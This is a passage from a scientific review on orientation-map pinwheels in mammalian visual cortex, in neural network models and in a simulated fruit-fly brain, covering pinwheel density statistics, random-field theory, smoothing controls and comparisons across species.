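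An untrained model can also show an orientation map when its wiring is copied from a real brain. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly from a reconstruction of its 138,639 neurons and their connections. They stimulated the early visual neurons with bars at different angles. Farther along the pathway, neurons with similar preferred orientations clustered together. The layout of a neuron's direct inputs predicted its preferred orientation with an average error of 13.7°.

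Liew and colleagues found pinwheel-like points only after averaging preferences over nearby neurons. Such averaging can create these points even from a random layout. Part of the order reflects cell type. In the layer with the most selective neurons, 1,245 of 1,710 belonged to three types, each with largely its own preferences. The original map excluded these types, but according to an erratum, the overall pattern remains when they are included. The simulation is evidence that wiring can contain a map, but it cannot show how learning would form one, because the fly's connections were fixed from the start.

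## How closely the model maps match the cortex

A spatial loss or a neighbourhood rule makes neighbouring units similar by design, so a smooth orientation map is weak evidence that a model resembles V1. Properties the designer did not specify make better tests, such as the number of pinwheels relative to the column spacing, the distances between pinwheels, and the angle at which contours of the orientation map cross those of the spatial frequency map.

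### Column spacing and pinwheel density

In most models the column spacing, Λ, has no natural value in millimetres, because the designer chose the size of the sheet. Models can instead be compared with the cortex by taking the distance over which receptive fields move to an entirely new part of the scene and dividing it by Λ. In monkey V1 that distance is about 2 mm, so the ratio is two to four if Λ is 0.5–1 mm. A model whose sheet follows the layout of the image also has both distances, so its ratio should be similar. An 8 × 8 sheet of shared filters has no such ratio, because every filter operates at every image position.

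Pinwheel density can also be independent of the unit of length. Keil and Wolf define it as

ρ = N Λ² / L²

where N is the number of pinwheels on a square sheet with sides of length L. They write the map as a complex number z at each point, whose angle is twice the preferred orientation, and count the points where z is zero. To measure Λ, they compare the map around each point with short wave patterns of many sizes and directions, take the size that fits best, and average over the sheet.

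A 4 mm square with 50 pinwheels and a column spacing of 1 mm has ρ = 50/16 = 3.1. Stretching the square to 8 mm doubles both L and Λ, so ρ stays the same. However, ρ depends on Λ², so overestimating the column spacing by 5% raises ρ by about 10%. Two studies with the same pinwheel count can therefore report different densities if their estimates of column spacing differ.

### About π pinwheels per Λ²

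In 2010, Matthias Kaschube and colleagues reported that ρ is almost identical in tree shrews, ferrets and galagos (small primates also called bushbabies), and close to π. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, reanalysed those recordings and added 13 hemispheres from cats:

| Animals | Sample | Pinwheels per Λ² | 95% interval | Mean distance to nearest pinwheel |
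|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 | 0.364 Λ |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 | 0.363 Λ |
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 | 0.355 Λ |
| Ferret reared in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 | 0.346 Λ |
| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 | 0.366 Λ |

The nearest pinwheel that turns in the opposite direction is about 0.40 Λ away on average, and the nearest that turns in the same direction is about 0.52 Λ away.

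The agreement is surprising because these animals are only distantly related and wire V1 differently. In cats, cells in the cortical layer that receives input from the geniculate nucleus are already orientation-selective, whereas in tree shrews the selectivity first arises from circuits within the cortex. According to Schottdorf and colleagues, their last common ancestor was a small shrew-like mammal that probably had no orientation columns, so the same layout may have evolved more than once.

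They turn the measurements into a benchmark with six numbers: the pinwheel density, three nearest-neighbour distances, and two measures of how much the density varies from place to place. A model fails if any of the six falls outside the range spanned by the intervals for the separate groups of animals, which for density is 2.93–3.42. They also give stricter ranges from the pooled data, such as 3.09–3.19 for density. But for two of the distances, the pooled average in their table lies slightly outside the pooled range, so the wider ranges are the safer benchmark.

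The variation between places determines how large a model sheet has to be. For a region of area A, measured in units of Λ², the standard deviation of the density is

SD(A) = c (ρ/A)^γ

with c about 1.05 and γ about 0.40. That gives 1.7 for a region of 1 Λ², 0.7 for 10 Λ² and 0.3 for 100 Λ². An 8 × 8 sheet of filters has room for only one or two cycles in each direction, or 1–4 Λ², so its pinwheel density cannot separate a good model from a bad one.

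Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012) objected to Kaschube's finding in *Comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"*, where they conjectured that pinwheel density scales with body and brain size. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and did not support this. They think size constrains the evolution of the visual cortex but does not determine its layout.

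*Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* has since reported a lower mean density of 2.62, from six measurements in tammar wallabies (standard deviation 0.40). The standard error is 0.16, so the mean is about three standard errors below π. Underestimating Λ by 9% would produce a gap this large. The same paper gives 3.09 for the cat, compared with 3.24 in Schottdorf and colleagues, so estimates for a single species differ by 5%. A density of π is well supported for the species in the table, but it may not hold for all mammals.

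Researchers also disagree about what produces the value. Kaschube and colleagues explained it with a model in which cortical neurons suppress one another over long distances, which predicts a density of π. Other theories predict different densities. In *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (II) Numerical Studies*, Reichl, Heide and colleagues (2012) simulated maps of orientation and other properties that influence each other as they develop. The pinwheels settled into regular lattices with about 3.5 or 5.2 pinwheels per Λ², or the maps turned into stripes. Neither making the two maps repeat at different distances nor adding more maps produced realistic irregular maps.

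### Pinwheels in random maps

Pinwheels do not require learning, images or neurons. *The cortical V1 transform as a heterogeneous Poisson problem* (2022) draws a realistic-looking orientation map by adding up plane waves that have the same wavelength, different directions and random weights. In a slightly simplified form, with distances measured in wavelengths,

z(x, y) = Σₖ cₖ exp[2πi(x cos αₖ + y sin αₖ)]

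where αₖ is the direction of wave k and cₖ is its weight. Half the angle of z gives the preferred orientation, and pinwheels lie wherever the waves cancel.

The expected number of pinwheels follows from a short calculation. Suppose the real part a and the imaginary part b are independent Gaussian random fields with variance s² and no preferred direction. The fraction of the sheet on which z falls inside a tiny disc of area ε around zero is ε/(2πs²). Each pinwheel accounts for a patch of area ε/|J|, where

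J = (∂a/∂x)(∂b/∂y) − (∂a/∂y)(∂b/∂x)

The number of pinwheels per unit area is therefore the mean of |J| divided by 2πs². Each of the four slopes is Gaussian with variance s²⟨k²⟩/2. Here k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k² weighted by the power at each wavelength. For four independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, the mean of |J| equals that variance, which gives

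pinwheels per unit area = ⟨k²⟩ / 4π

If the field has only one wavelength, Λ, then k = 2π/Λ and the density is π/Λ². A random map can therefore have the density that Kaschube and colleagues found.

With a range of wavelengths, the random map has more pinwheels. If Λ is defined as 2π/⟨k⟩, then

ρ = π⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² = π(1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of k divided by its mean. A spread of 20% gives 3.27 and a spread of 40% gives 3.64. This fits a result that Lee, Yahyanejad and Kardar, in *Symmetry considerations and development of pinwheels in visual maps*, attribute to Wolf and Geisel: while a map is first forming, its density cannot be lower than π/Λ².

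Real maps contain a range of wavelengths, and their pinwheel density of about π is lower than that of a random map with the same mix. Schottdorf and colleagues found that the pinwheel density of random fields fell within the range for any species only if the fields' wavelengths were much more alike than those in measured maps. A model therefore has to reproduce both a density near π and the mix of wavelengths found in the cortex. Keil and Wolf also report that real pinwheels are arranged differently from randomly placed points and from the pinwheels of random orientation patterns.

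Random fields may still describe how an orientation map first forms. *Invariant Gaussian fields on homogeneous spaces* (2016) notes that useful models of early development treat an individual's map as one sample from such a field.

Schottdorf and colleagues tested a biological version of the random account, a theory that goes back to Soodak. In this theory, a V1 cell receives most of its input from two neighbouring retinal ganglion cells, one excited by light and the other by dark, and prefers edges at right angles to the line between them. The arrangement of cells in the retina would then determine the map in the cortex. If the two types of ganglion cell lie on perfect hexagonal grids, the grids interfere and produce a regular map with a pinwheel density of ρ = 2√3, or 3.46. Moving the cells at random raised the density above this value. With the most realistic model of the retina, the map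 had no typical column spacing at all. After they filtered the map to impose one, its pinwheel density was statistically indistinguishable from that of a Gaussian random field.

### Controls for smoothing

Many studies smooth a map before counting its pinwheels, and smoothing can create pinwheels even when the preferences are random. If a sheet has very many units with white-noise preferences, blurring it with a Gaussian of standard deviation s gives a field with ⟨k²⟩ = 1/s², and so a pinwheel density of 1/(4πs²). With s = 0.1 mm, this is about 8 pinwheels per mm², the same as in an orderly cortex with a column spacing of 0.63 mm. White noise blurred with s = 0.115 mm would also give the 6 per mm² reported for the model of motion direction.

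The normalised density is a better guide than the raw count, because blurred white noise has ρ = 4 whatever the width of the blur. But the difference between 4 and π disappears if the estimate of Λ is 11% too low, so studies that smooth their maps need further controls:

- **Shuffled units.** Exchange the tuning curves among the units at random, smooth the result in the same way and count again. This gives the number of pinwheels due to smoothing alone.
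- **Several widths.** Doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 mm cuts the count for white noise from about 8 to 2 per mm². The pinwheels of a real map should stay in place as long as s remains well below Λ.
- **Random phases.** Split z into waves, keep the strength of each wave and replace its phase with a random one. The new map is about as smooth as the original and has the same mix of wavelengths, so it is a harder comparison than shuffled units.
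- **Original units.** Check that the unsmoothed preferences around each pinwheel turn through 180° in order.

The last control matters because smoothing can alter the map. In the perfectly regular version of the retinal theory, the unsmoothed map was a patchwork in which preferred orientation changed abruptly over less than 200 micrometres. Smoothing changed the preferred orientation by more than 45° at about a fifth of all locations.

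The pinwheel count can also depend on when it is made. In many models of developing maps, pinwheels form early and then disappear in pairs, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, until only stripes remain. Lee and colleagues prevented this by making the interaction between two points depend on how their preferred orientations lie relative to the line joining them, to imitate connections that favour cells along the same contour. The pinwheels then survived, but in a square lattice. They also found a weak dependence of this kind, at most about 20%, in one map from a monkey and one from a cat. A model that resembles V1 halfway through training might lose its pinwheels later, so reporting the density at several stages would be useful.

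### The angle between gradients

V1 also has a map of preferred spatial frequency. At each point the preferred orientation θ changes fastest in one direction along the surface, and the logarithm of the preferred frequency, f, changes fastest in another. The angle ψ between these two directions, which are called gradients, satisfies

cos ψ = |∇θ · ∇f| / (|∇θ| |∇f|)

and lies between 0° and 90°. If the two maps are unrelated, all angles are equally likely and the average is 45°. Using two-photon imaging in macaque V1, Ian Nauhaus and colleagues found that the gradients tend to be perpendicular.

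When the gradients of orientation and frequency are perpendicular, every combination of the two occurs close together. Along a band of cells that prefer vertical edges, for example, the preferred frequency varies. If the gradients were parallel, the frequency would stay the same along the band, and a small region would lack many combinations.

None of the spatial losses includes this angle, so it is a more demanding test than smoothness. Qian and colleagues' trained network with lateral connections showed the perpendicular tendency. But neighbouring points are not independent measurements, so a small sheet can show too many large angles by chance. Shifting one map across the other by random distances and recalculating the angles would show how often this happens. Leaving out points where the frequency hardly changes also helps, because the direction of its gradient there is mostly noise.

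A model can match the angles at which the orientation map meets other maps and still have the wrong layout. Reichl and colleagues chose a coupling that reproduced these angles well, but the model's pinwheels settled into lattices with too high a density. Testing a model therefore requires measuring both the angles and the pinwheel density.

### Species with tuning but no map

Rodents and rabbits have orientation-tuned cells in a salt-and-pepper arrangement, so orientation tuning can exist without a map in animals as well as in networks. The arrangement is not completely random in mice, where cells in narrow vertical clusters about 30 micrometres across have similar preferences, but these clusters do not form a repeating map. In this respect, a locally connected network without a spatial loss is a better model of mouse visual cortex than of monkey visual cortex.

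A large visual cortex is neither necessary nor sufficient for an orientation map. *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?* (Schmidt and Wolf, 2021) compares the agouti, a large day-active rodent, with the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates. The agouti's V1 covers 320 mm², and its cells are only slightly less selective for orientation than a cat's, but it has no orientation map. The mouse lemur's V1 covers only 48 mm² and has pinwheels.

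**Wiring length.** Koulakov and Chklovskii proposed in 2001 that the layout minimises the length of connections. If cells connect mainly to others with similar preferences, the shortest wiring gives pinwheels, and if they connect regardless of preference, it gives a salt-and-pepper arrangement. But *A simple model for detailed visual cortex maps predicts fixed hypercolumn sizes* (Weigand and Cuntz, 2020) points out that later recordings showed rodent cells also connect preferentially to cells with similar preferences. Short wiring may still explain why maps are useful, but a simple difference in how cells connect does not explain why rodents lack them.

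Weigand and Cuntz vary the number of neurons in a model while keeping the connection rule the same. Each model neuron has a place in the visual field and one of 100 preferred orientations, and neurons with similar preferences connect to each other. t-SNE, a standard method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions, then places neurons with similar connections close together. Large networks form pinwheels, while networks with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels form a salt-and-pepper layout. In animal data, Weigand and Cuntz find about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel across species, which would put the threshold at roughly 9 million neurons.

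The constant number of neurons per pinwheel fits the mouse lemur, whose columns are larger than its small brain would suggest. Schmidt and Wolf also report that the number of neurons per hypercolumn seems to be constant in primates. The threshold for maps fits the agouti badly, because its V1 seems to have at least as many neurons as that of some species with maps. The method also resembles sorting a network's filters after training, since the tuning and connections are fixed before the neurons get their positions. Weigand and Cuntz say that the movement of neurons in their procedure does not correspond to any realistic process of development.

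**Retinal sampling.** Jang and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a map forms when V1 is large relative to the retina. Schmidt and Wolf calculate the ratio of the two areas:

| Species | V1 area / retinal area | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Agouti | 0.64 | Salt-and-pepper |
| Tree shrew | 0.60 | Pinwheels |
| Mouse lemur | 0.40 | Pinwheels |

The theory wrongly predicts a map for the agouti and none for the mouse lemur. SUNY Optometry's *How brains form visual maps* describes a related theory, which attributes the diversity of maps to how densely the brain samples visual space. Denser sampling brings more inputs to the cortex for each point in the scene. Sampling density is different from the ratio of areas, so the agouti and the mouse lemur do not directly refute this second theory.

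The ratio of ganglion cell density at the centre of the retina to density at the edge does separate the species. It is 22 in the mouse lemur but only 2.9 in the agouti. Ibbotson and Jung proposed this ratio as a predictor before the data from these two species were available. But rodents and rabbits belong to one branch of the evolutionary tree, where low ratios are typical. Almost any trait the branch's members share will predict the layout, so the many rodents without maps count as little more than one independent case.

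Schmidt and Wolf conclude that ancestry matters and that the salt-and-pepper layout may have evolved first. Their conclusion describes the pattern but doesn't give a mechanism. Possible mechanisms from modeling include the kind of pooling the next stage performs, but these need to be tested on more than one evolutionary branch without maps.

Networks could also be tested with gratings of different spatial frequencies. When the spatial frequency doubles, the preferred orientation of cells in rodent V1 shifts by around 30°, whereas in the cat it stays nearly the same. In a model by Pattadkal and colleagues, the shifts occur because rodent cells collect inputs with different orientations at random. A network with a V1-like map should keep nearly the same map at different frequencies, but a study that uses gratings of a single wavelength cannot test this.

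### The fruit fly

The simulated fruit-fly brain in the study by Liew and colleagues has a different kind of orientation map. Away from the centre of the optic lobe, neurons tended to prefer the orientation at right angles to the line joining them to the centre, so their preferred orientations form a pattern of concentric circles. The preferred orientation turns through 360° around the centre, so every orientation appears twice, compared with once around a cortical pinwheel. The fly's pattern also spans the whole lobe instead of repeating every Λ, so it is not meaningful to compare pinwheel density for the map as a whole.

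Liew and colleagues compared 858 vertical columns with versions whose preferred orientations they had shuffled. In the outer part of the medulla, an early region of the fly's visual pathway, preferences within a column were clearly more alike than in the shuffled versions, and in an inner part the difference was smaller. The comparison is good evidence of local order in the simulation, but it does not test the pinwheel-like points, which appeared after smoothing. Nobody has yet confirmed the map in living flies. If it is real, a brain without a cortex can arrange neurons by orientation, though not necessarily for the same reason as a monkey's brain.

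### Maps before visual experience

Ferrets reared in the dark have orientation maps with nearly normal statistics. Their pinwheel density of 3.30 is slightly above π but within the range for ordinary cats, and the distances between their pinwheels are also close to normal. Raising animals among stripes at one angle changes how many cells prefer each orientation, but the columns remain. Schmidt and Wolf think this is probably because the columns begin to form before birth.

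Nguyen and Freeman (2019), in *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity*, simulate how this selectivity could develop in the cat. Each cortical cell starts with equally strong input from channels that respond to light and to dark. These channels lie side by side, so their signals almost cancel and the cell responds weakly. At each step, the program strengthens the connections from one randomly chosen channel and keeps the change only in cortical cells whose response increases. Light and dark inputs gradually separate within each receptive field. Responses become about ten times as large and tuning much sharper.

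The map of preferred orientations hardly changes during this process, because it is already present in the weak responses at the start. Nguyen and Freeman could largely predict the final map from the positions of the light and dark channels alone, which indicates that the layout arises separately from the sharpening of the tuning. But Schottdorf and colleagues found too many pinwheels in maps derived from realistic retinas, so the retina may provide a rough layout that interactions within the cortex then rearrange.

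Networks trained on photographs usually combine these stages. The All-TNN, for example, learns both its tuning and map from the same images, so its early epochs are a poor model of an infant's visual cortex. Its training is easier to compare with evolution and development together.

Training on photographs can help identify which constraints can produce a map. It cannot show that natural images are necessary, and the ferrets reared in the dark suggest that they are not. To imitate development more closely, researchers could first train the network on simulated waves of retinal activity, measure its pinwheel density, and then train it on photographs. If the network develops as the ferret does, the photographs should sharpen its tuning without moving most of the pinwheels.
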